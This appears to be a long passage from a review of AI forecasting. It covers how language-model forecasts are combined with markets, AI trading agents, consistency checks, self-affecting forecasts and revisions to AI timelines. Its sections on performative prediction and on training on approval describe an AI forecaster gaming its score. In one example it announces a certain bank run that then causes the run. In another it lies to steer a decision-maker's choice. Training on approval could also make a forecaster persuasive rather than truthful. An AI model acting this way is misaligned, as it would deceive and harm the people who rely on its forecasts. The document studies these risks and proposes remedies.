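The nine who did best were unusually curious, humble about what they knew and good at seeing other people's perspectives. Among everyone with AI, intelligence test scores didn't predict accuracy. However, Ming grouped people afterwards, based on how they had worked. Teammates also influenced each other, so nine people provide less evidence than nine separate trials would. Ming also tried a model that asked questions and would not give answers. A slightly larger share of its users reasoned well (30%, compared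 with 21%), but users rated it only 1 or 2 out of 10.

Combining the forecasts with a formula is more predictable. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, used 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The existing forecasts scored 0.0757 after recalibration and the best language model scored 0.0946, but combining them with the forecasts of four language models improved the score to 0.0732. A less accurate forecaster can help if its disagreements tend to point towards the truth. In its simplest form, the method is:

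combined forecast = existing forecast + weight × (model's forecast − existing forecast)

If the market's forecast is 70%, the model's is 55% and the model's weight is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. In the study, the models' combined weight averaged about 0.20 on questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 on those with the most. At 0.03, the model would barely change the market's 70%. Showing the models the existing forecast first roughly halved what they added, so it is better to ask an AI for its forecast before showing it the market's.

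The gain is only 3.35%, and the forecasts came from older open models that answered past questions without searching. In a later test on 1,173 questions, the gain was similar but could have been due to chance. Better systems may add more, even in heavily traded markets. Alur and colleagues found that the AIA Forecaster, which can search, was less accurate than the prices in these markets, but that combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone.

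### AI traders

To make money in a prediction market, a trader has to disagree with the price and be right often enough to cover the costs. Zhang and colleagues tested six AI models on Kalshi, starting each with $10,000 of real money in January 2026. After 57 days, the models had lost between 16% and 31%, and those that did more research did no better.

On Polymarket, the same models lost only 1.1% on average. They could trade in any market on Polymarket but only in a fixed list of markets on Kalshi. But they also traded on Polymarket for only about half as long. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now well behind the best, and they had only basic tools. This may be why their results differ so much from those of the founder whose AI reportedly turned $35 into $2 million.

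A good forecaster can be a bad trader. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) treats turning a forecast into a bet as a separate skill. For example, if traders can buy a contract for 62 cents and sell it for 58, one who correctly puts the probability at 61% can't expect to profit from either. When a profitable bet is available, the trader still has to decide how much to risk.

Ordinary investors can now use AI traders too. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in September an investing app began letting customers' AI agents bet on events.

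### Will prediction markets still be useful?

Alexander thinks that AI will make prediction markets unnecessary for accurate forecasts, but that people will still need them to settle disagreements between AIs. Suppose your AI predicts that a candidate would be a great president and mine predicts a disaster, and each of us suspects the other's AI of political bias. We could trust whichever AI makes more money in the markets, or use the market price. Alexander also expects cheap AI labour to improve markets, because hundreds of AI agents could bet on questions too obscure to interest human traders.

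The opposite view is that markets are a wasteful way to do research, and that people have relied on them mainly because competition and money attract forecasters. Traders repeat each other's work and have good reason to keep what they learn secret. AI systems generally do what they are told, so a developer could divide a hard question among them, have some check the others' work, save the findings for later questions and publish the reasoning. An article in Asterisk adds that a chatbot, unlike a market, can answer follow-up questions and help people act on a forecast. The article's author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts.

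One problem for Alexander's view is that the money isn't going to useful questions. Trading on Kalshi and Polymarket doubled between May and July 2026, but *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of the growth to sport. The Asterisk article classed only 6,797 of about 194,000 markets as potentially useful, and trading in those had not grown since late 2024. AI traders looking for profit will probably choose the markets with the most money, so someone would have to subsidize markets on more important questions to attract them.

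AI traders may also all make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. At that level, averaging the forecasts of any number of similar models removes at most 23% of the variance in their errors. However, the correlation overstates how much the models share faults, because some errors come from events nobody could have predicted. Even two forecasters who both gave the best possible probabilities would have errors with a correlation of 1. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many newer models' forecasts are also highly correlated.

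Markets have an advantage over simply averaging AI forecasts. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average of many models had about twice the market's Brier score, where lower is better. The paper attributes this to traders choosing subjects they know about, betting repeatedly and reacting to each other, while each model answered once without seeing the others' forecasts. A coordinated group of AIs could also exchange information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes research in which discussion improved accuracy among different models, but not among copies of the same model.

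There are also ways to combine the two approaches. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, have each AI give a forecast and a stake, and use the stakes as weights in the average. Each AI's payout is:

payout = stake × (own score − a benchmark based on the others' scores − c × stake)

Here a higher score is better, and c is a constant that penalizes large stakes. An AI earns the most by forecasting honestly and staking in proportion to how much it expects to beat the benchmark. If it expects to do worse, it should stake nothing. In tests, this method was about as accurate as methods that set the weights centrally, and the AIs didn't have to share their private information. So it could suit rival companies that want a joint forecast without showing each other their data. But like a market, it can reward forecasters only when the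 answer is known, so it works poorly for questions that take decades to resolve.

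## Can a forecast be trusted if it cannot be checked or if it changes the outcome?

Scores, markets and wagers all depend on finding out what happened, which takes fourteen years for a forecast about 2040. Other forecasts resolve quickly but influence the event they predict, which makes it harder to say what an accurate forecast would have been.

### What a good short-term record is worth

An AI forecaster that has done well on thousands of three-month questions is probably good at weighing evidence. That is only a weak reason to trust its forecasts for 2040, because an error too small to notice over three months can become very large over fourteen years.

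Suppose a certain war has a 2% chance of starting in any three-month period. One forecaster says 2% and another says 1%. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by only 0.0001, and it would take roughly 3,000 such questions to tell them apart. But the fourteen years to the end of 2040 contain 56 three-month periods. If both extend their estimates that far, the first gives a 68% chance of war and the second gives 43%.

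This calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, which short-term questions don't test. A forecaster can usually assume that alliances, laws and technologies will stay roughly as they are for three months, but that assumption is much less safe over fourteen years.

There is a little direct evidence about long-range forecasts. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. It used subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Accuracy tended to fall the further ahead the forecast was, but faster on some subjects than on others. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise therefore helps with some forecasts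 decades ahead, but a good record on one subject may not carry over to another.

Tests like this are rare because someone must have asked a precise question decades earlier. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points out that vague wording is often a bigger problem in long-range forecasts than in short ones. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to compare with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. It is harder to write a precise question about a technology that nobody has built yet.

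New tests are also slow to produce results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a large tournament on threats to humanity's survival. Only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes when it was analyzed. One aim was to see whether people who are accurate about the near future make different forecasts about long-term risks. Even a strong link would only show what accurate short-term forecasters believe about those risks, and they could still be wrong.

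### Checking forecasts against each other

Consistency checks test whether a forecaster's answers to related questions obey the rules of probability, so they can be run before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

Suppose the forecaster will trade at those prices, paying 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. You sell the forecaster one of each and collect $1.10. Exactly one contract pays out, which costs you $1, so you make 10 cents whatever happens.

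*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in this way. In its version, the price moves as the trader buys or sells, so the trader would make only about 1 cent from the 60% and 50% forecasts in a small market. The measure gives more weight to gaps near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but the trader would make nearly 6 cents from them.

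The researchers applied ten consistency checks to several language models. One check compared a model's forecasts for the same question asked in different words. Another tested whether the forecast chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equaled the forecast chance of both. The table shows how strongly consistency correlated with accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. A positive number means more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

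| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question in different words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did, although a second way of measuring inconsistency raised their correlations to 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional check did best, but with ten checks and few forecasters, part of its lead could be luck.

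The models were also much weaker than today's, and the questions resolved within months. Nobody yet knows whether consistency predicts accuracy over longer periods. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by 2028, which should provide some evidence.

### Why consistent forecasts can still be wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the first two checks in the table. One that gives a 90% chance to an event that never happens also passes, as long as it gives a 10% chance to the event not happening.

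Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by adjusting them until they were consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used to adjust them, but they weren't reliably more accurate or better on other checks.

In the 60% and 50% example, the natural repair is to change the forecasts to 55% and 45%. This reduces their total squared error by 0.005 whatever happens. But if the event happens, 55% was a worse forecast than 60% for someone who only wanted to know about the event.

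*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, November 2026) gets better results by also using the reasoning behind each forecast. For each question, a language model writes several related ones, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% or by at least 5%. A forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answers them separately. A smaller model, trained for this task, then reads all the answers and reasoning and revises the forecasts together.

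On ForecastBench questions, this improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82–90%. Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7%. Part of the benefit may come from making more forecasts, since averaging ten runs on the same question improved the score by 6.6%.

When asked to reconcile the forecasts, a model without the special training removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse.

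This method doesn't solve the problem of forecasting 2040. Yuan and colleagues trained the smaller model partly on the outcomes of past questions, and long-range questions don't have outcomes yet. The researchers could train the model today to make consistent forecasts about 2040, but they couldn't use the same method to make those forecasts accurate.

### When many models agree

If we can't check a forecast against the outcome, we could ask several AI models and see whether they agree. Whether this helps depends on how independent their errors are. Aitchison and colleagues use a formula that splits the error of an average forecast into two parts:

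squared error of the average = average squared error of the models − average squared distance of the models from their average

Suppose two models forecast 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 from their average of 70%, so the second term is 0.01, and the squared error of the average is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

We can measure the second term today, but not the first. If ten models all give an event a 70% chance of happening by 2040, their disagreement is zero, but they could all be right or all be making the same mistake.

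The three older models that Spiro tested all gave too much probability to "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This shared bias is clearer evidence of a common fault than the high correlation between their errors. Averaging the models would leave most of it in place. Spiro suggests that the models may err together because they learned from much of the same text, or because developers trained them in similar ways to be helpful.

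Having the models discuss the question doesn't necessarily help. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that models given identical evidence tended to follow each other instead of correcting each other, and did little better than a single model. Giving each model different evidence works better, but it doesn't remove errors that they all learned in training.

Human forecasters could provide a separate check, unless they start copying the models. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human crowd's forecasts moved towards what language models would have predicted, but both were moving towards the truth. After accounting for this, Spiro found no clear influence from the models, though the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

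### Training on approval instead of outcomes

If developers can't train a long-range forecaster on outcomes, they may train it on people's opinions of its answers. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns that rewarding answers people find helpful could make an AI tool more persuasive instead of more truthful. Its main concern is AI that does conceptual research, where it is hard to say what counts as a right answer, but it says the problem may also affect very long-run forecasts, which have right answers that nobody can check yet.

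Suppose users compare two reports about 2040, one that tells a clear story and gives a probability of 85%, and another that lists reasons for doubt and gives 55%. If most users prefer the first and developers train on their ratings, the system learns to tell clear stories and sound confident. Developers would soon notice the problem on three-month questions because the system's scores would get worse. But forecasts about 2040 can't be scored for years, so in the meantime developers might see only that customers were happier.

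Using another AI as the judge doesn't remove the difficulty, because the forecaster could inherit the judge's errors. Forethought considers ordinary forecasting much safer, since tools can build a record that anyone can inspect.

It also suggests training language models only on text from before a set date. For example, a model trained only on text written by 2000 could forecast 2014, and researchers could score the forecast immediately. This would be the most direct test of long-range methods, but there is much less digital text from before 2000, and a method that worked for those fourteen years might not work for the next fourteen.

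### Forecasts that change the outcome

Other forecasts can be checked, but publishing them affects the result. Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and cites the writer Carissa Véliz, who argues that you can be certain where someone will be tomorrow only if you control them. But a forecast can change the outcome even when nobody intends it to.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay. The bank charges the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to fail. The paper calls such predictions "performative". They are also called self-affecting forecasts, meaning forecasts whose publication changes the chance of the predicted event.

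Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a city's petrol stations will run out of fuel this week. The higher the number, the more drivers rush to fill their tanks, so that:

true chance = 0.2 + 0.5p

If the forecaster publishes 80%, the true chance becomes 60%, and if they publish 10%, it becomes 25%. Only a forecast of 40% is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the true chance after it is published, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

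The forecaster could find it by trial and error. After publishing 80% and seeing shortages 60% of the time, they would publish 60%, then 50%, then 45%, and so on towards 40%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a model repeatedly retrained on the results of its own predictions settles in a similar way, provided the world doesn't react too strongly and the scoring method meets certain conditions.

Sometimes no forecast can match the outcome that follows from it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge in Covid-19 is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the surge, which is otherwise certain. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the surge, while a forecast of 50% or lower is followed by one.

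According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions to a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can be self-consistent, meaning that it remains accurate after people react to it.

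For a yes-or-no event, a forecast that remains accurate after publication exists whenever the true chance changes smoothly with the forecast. On a graph of the true chance against the published forecast, both from 0 to 1, the two are equal along the diagonal. A curve without jumps that crosses the whole square from left to right must meet that diagonal somewhere. In the Covid example, the curve jumps over the diagonal at 50% instead of meeting it.

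Perdomo proves that even with jumps, a computer can learn to make well-calibrated forecasts if it can choose between them at random, but these forecasts may be useless. In the Covid example, a forecaster could toss a coin each week and publish either 49% or 51%. A surge would follow every 49% forecast and no 51% forecast, so surges would occur in about half the weeks. The forecaster would look well calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help a hospital decide how many beds to prepare.

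### Why a good score can reward a bad forecast

The Brier score reliably rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the event. If the true chance is t and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is t(1 − t) + (q − t)². The first term is smallest when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible, so a forecaster whose report affects t can improve the score by making the event more predictable.

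In the fuel example, the honest forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.24. A forecast of 0% would lower the true chance of a shortage to 20%. The first term would then fall to 0.16 and the penalty for being wrong would add 0.04, giving a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.20. A forecaster who cared only about the score would say that a shortage was impossible, even though it would still have a one in five chance of happening.

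Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem affects every scoring rule that normally rewards only honest forecasts, including the Brier score. For each such rule, there are cases in which the self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

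They also give an example with several self-consistent forecasts. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true chance of a run is:

true chance = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true as stated. The table adds the expected Brier scores.

| Published forecast | True chance of a bank run | Expected Brier score |
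|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A system that maximises its score would choose one of the more extreme self-consistent forecasts over 60%. But it would score even better by announcing that a run is certain. The bank would then almost certainly fail, even though a forecast of 10% would have been accurate and would probably have left it standing.

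So far, this danger is theoretical. Developers train most AI forecasters on past events, which forecasts cannot change. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways the behaviour could still appear. A system might consider several possible forecasts and pick the one it expects to score best, or companies might keep whichever systems have the best records without knowing why they do well. Forethought thinks people would have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before the problem became serious, which leaves time to prepare.

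### Possible remedies and their costs

Developers can train a system to match the results of its last published forecast, without rewarding it for changing those results. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this leads to self-consistent forecasts. In the fuel example, the forecast settles at 40%. In the bank example, it depends on the starting point. A forecast that starts slightly above 60% rises towards 90%, and one that starts slightly below 60% falls towards 10%. The forecasts become honest, but nobody has decided whether the bank should survive. Prediction markets have a similar property if each trader is too small to move the price much.

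Changing the scoring rule works less well. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the best report as close to the truth as anyone likes. But under these rules, the penalty for the same error varies enormously with the forecast. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake for forecasts near two thirds and only a few cents near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to the truth.

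Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the true chance, so that the forecaster gains nothing from making the event more predictable. Nobody can see the true chance, but if the same forecast applies to two independent cases, we can multiply the two errors:

(forecast − first outcome) × (forecast − second outcome)

On average, this measure equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. A bank with many similar borrowers could use it. It wouldn't work for a question about 2040, because the year will happen only once.

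Conditional forecasts can solve the Covid problem. The forecaster says that a surge is certain without distancing and won't happen with it. Both statements stay correct whatever the government decides. Climate scientists similarly predict temperatures under several levels of pollution. But the conditions have to cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome. If the public also reacts to the forecast, a condition about government policy isn't enough.

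Forecasts used to choose between options can give the forecaster a reason to lie, as in decision markets. Hudson repeats an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which one option has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to pick the first, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster claims that the first has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second, and the expected score improves to 0.1875 because the second option's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie because the first option is never tried.

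Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one according to how much better it scores than the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps every forecaster equally. The decision-maker acts on the most favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster understates how good the better option is, another can forecast it accurately and score higher.

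The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and Hudson has tested the method only in a simple simulated setting. Errors shared by many models would weaken the method in practice, because if two AI forecasters are wrong in the same way, neither loses to the other.

A simpler approach is to forecast only a short way ahead, before anyone has time to react. Some Covid forecasters did this, but this approach rules out most questions that people need long warning about.

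### Do AI timelines fulfil themselves?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing most AI research itself. They could affect the outcome in either direction.

Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon may encourage both racing and caution. A government that expects a rival to have very powerful AI by 2030 has a reason to spend more and test less to get there first. Investors who believe the same forecast may pay for more computer chips, which brings the date closer. But a government that expects powerful AI in three years also has a reason to pass safety laws now, when it might have left the problem to its successors if it expected powerful AI in thirty years.

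Even if a forecast of AI timelines turns out to be accurate, publishing it may have done harm by encouraging a race. Suppose forecasters publish a probability p that AI will reach a certain level by 2030. The true chance might be 0.2 + 0.5p if the forecast encourages racing, or 0.5 − 0.25p if it encourages caution. A forecast of 40% is right in both cases, but raising the published number would raise the true chance in the first case and lower it in the second.

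Little direct evidence supports either side. The mathematical work shows what could happen but doesn't measure how companies or governments respond to timelines. Some leaders do read these forecasts. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance worried that China wouldn't pause too. His response fits the racing argument, but the scenario itself warns of the dangers of a race, and Vance may have held this view before reading it.

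Comparing timelines with spending wouldn't show whether one causes the other. When a new model does unexpectedly well, forecasters may shorten their timelines and investors may spend more, even if neither group pays attention to the other. Spiro had the same difficulty working out whether people were copying language models or just learning from the same news.

An experiment could show officials and investors either a short or a long AI timeline, chosen at random, and ask what they would do. It would measure only what people say they would do, but it could show whether different audiences react differently. Leading AI companies can see their own unpublished results, so a public forecast probably changes their plans less than it changes those of governments and outside investors.

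Forecasters could also publish conditional timelines, with one date if spending keeps growing and another if governments limit it. Readers could then see how much the date depends on people's choices, though only one of the two forecasts could be checked.

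## How well can people and machines forecast AI progress?

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress between early 2025 and late 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd reckons that when these leaders predicted something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

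The Forecasting Research Institute has similar evidence from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and the public. The table combines some of Todd's figures with results from two of the Institute's reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. One row uses the 80% time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes 80% of the time.

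| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd, 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey |
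| METR's 80% time horizon | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI has already beaten the forecast in four of the five rows, and in the fifth, METR's time horizon, it had nearly done so with more than seven months of the year left. These results probably share a cause, which makes them weaker evidence than they look. If the underlying models improve faster than people expect, forecasts of maths scores, coding scores and revenue will all be too low. The coding result also rests on very few problems. A reader of the Institute's report pointed out that the test had 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leaders had solved only one each, but each had solved a different one, so together they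 had already solved three.

Still, the Institute found in a September 2025 paper that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress even before these surveys, on three earlier tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long passages).

Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On a steady trend, a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. A score of 2% that doubles every three months reaches 32% after a year, but someone who expects it to gain two points each quarter would forecast 10%.

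Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

The superforecasters have since revised their views more than the experts have. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked respondents to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a 10-point scale. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030.

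LEAP's forecasters also predicted when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. LEAP defines AGI roughly as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median dates are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The short-term misses are a reason to suspect these dates are too late, but they don't show by how much. Automating the last few occupations could be much harder than passing a coding test.

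### Forecasts of 2025

In a survey reviewed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 421 people predicted what would happen in 2025 and did quite well at forecasting AI test scores. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
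|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

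The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score to 24% around the time of the survey. On Cybench, some forecasters didn't extrapolate the trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

The survey's revenue forecast started from an old figure, OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion. Someone who knew this and expected revenue to triple, which was at the high end of the forecasters' reasoning, would still have guessed too low, at $19.2 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

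Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, also missed badly on revenue. Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her revenue forecast was much too low and her test score forecasts were somewhat too high. People are usually thought to make the opposite mistakes.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these medians is about 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters.

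People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at forecasting scores than people who expected them later. So we can't use someone's accuracy about next year's scores to decide whether to believe their long-range dates, because people can agree about the scores and still disagree about how much they matter.

### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly publishes its forecasts and explains the changes, so its members' revisions are unusually easy to follow.

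Its main milestone for most of 2026 was the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* describes how the group's dates moved later during 2025, partly because progress was slower than expected. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, had a median date of late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median moved to mid-2028 in April.

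In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). They estimated the date in three ways, from METR's time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They preferred uplift, and their simplest version of that method is:

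months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's best guesses were that AI doubled engineers' speed (an uplift of 2), that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Together, these put the Automated Coder 5 × log₂(19) months away, or about 21 months, in May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. The average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff was 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound, 1.04, would push it back to spring 2030.

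The three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The methods' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent teams would be.

A harder milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. The group defines this roughly as when a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance it would arrive before 2029.

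On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November. On 10 November, all six authors said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down.

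### Good updating or weak models?

Large revisions can be reasonable, because forecasters should change their forecasts when they get surprising evidence. The group's dates have moved in both directions, which is a good sign because forecasters who know which way their next revision will go should make it now. A single surprise doesn't prove the forecasts were bad either, since events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25.

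But the group itself concluded that its model was wrong, and it had only tentative ideas about why.

The April revision also shows how much these dates can depend on measurement and judgement. One reason for the revision was that METR had released a new version of its test, on which progress looked faster. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems' results on both versions. If one system's time horizon was double another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one. This alone would shorten a doubling time of 5.5 months to about 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5, so much of the change may have come from the new test. The new test may well be more accurate, but in that case AI progress had not sped up as much as the revision suggests.

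Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. He may be right, but others can't easily check this kind of judgement.

In November, the group's simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group also ran its old model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave an earlier median of February 2027. That median deserves less weight because it comes from outlying simulations of a model that had just failed.

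The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction but came late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that AI companies had already been describing this pace, so many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The group's own records partly support him. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo noted this in August but moved his date by only one month because of it.

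The November revision looks like a sensible response to evidence that a better model would have predicted more closely, but the revision may still be too large. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of that range, the group will have to move its dates back again.

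### AI forecasters on AI questions

There is very little evidence about how well AI forecasters predict AI progress. They match the best humans on ForecastBench and FutureEval, but those results combine questions on all subjects. Metaculus lists artificial intelligence as one of 17 categories in its spring tournament, but bots and Pros shared only 99 questions, or about six per category if they were evenly spread. The published results give no separate score for AI questions. ForecastBench's overall score is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI progress, because half its questions come from databases on other subjects.

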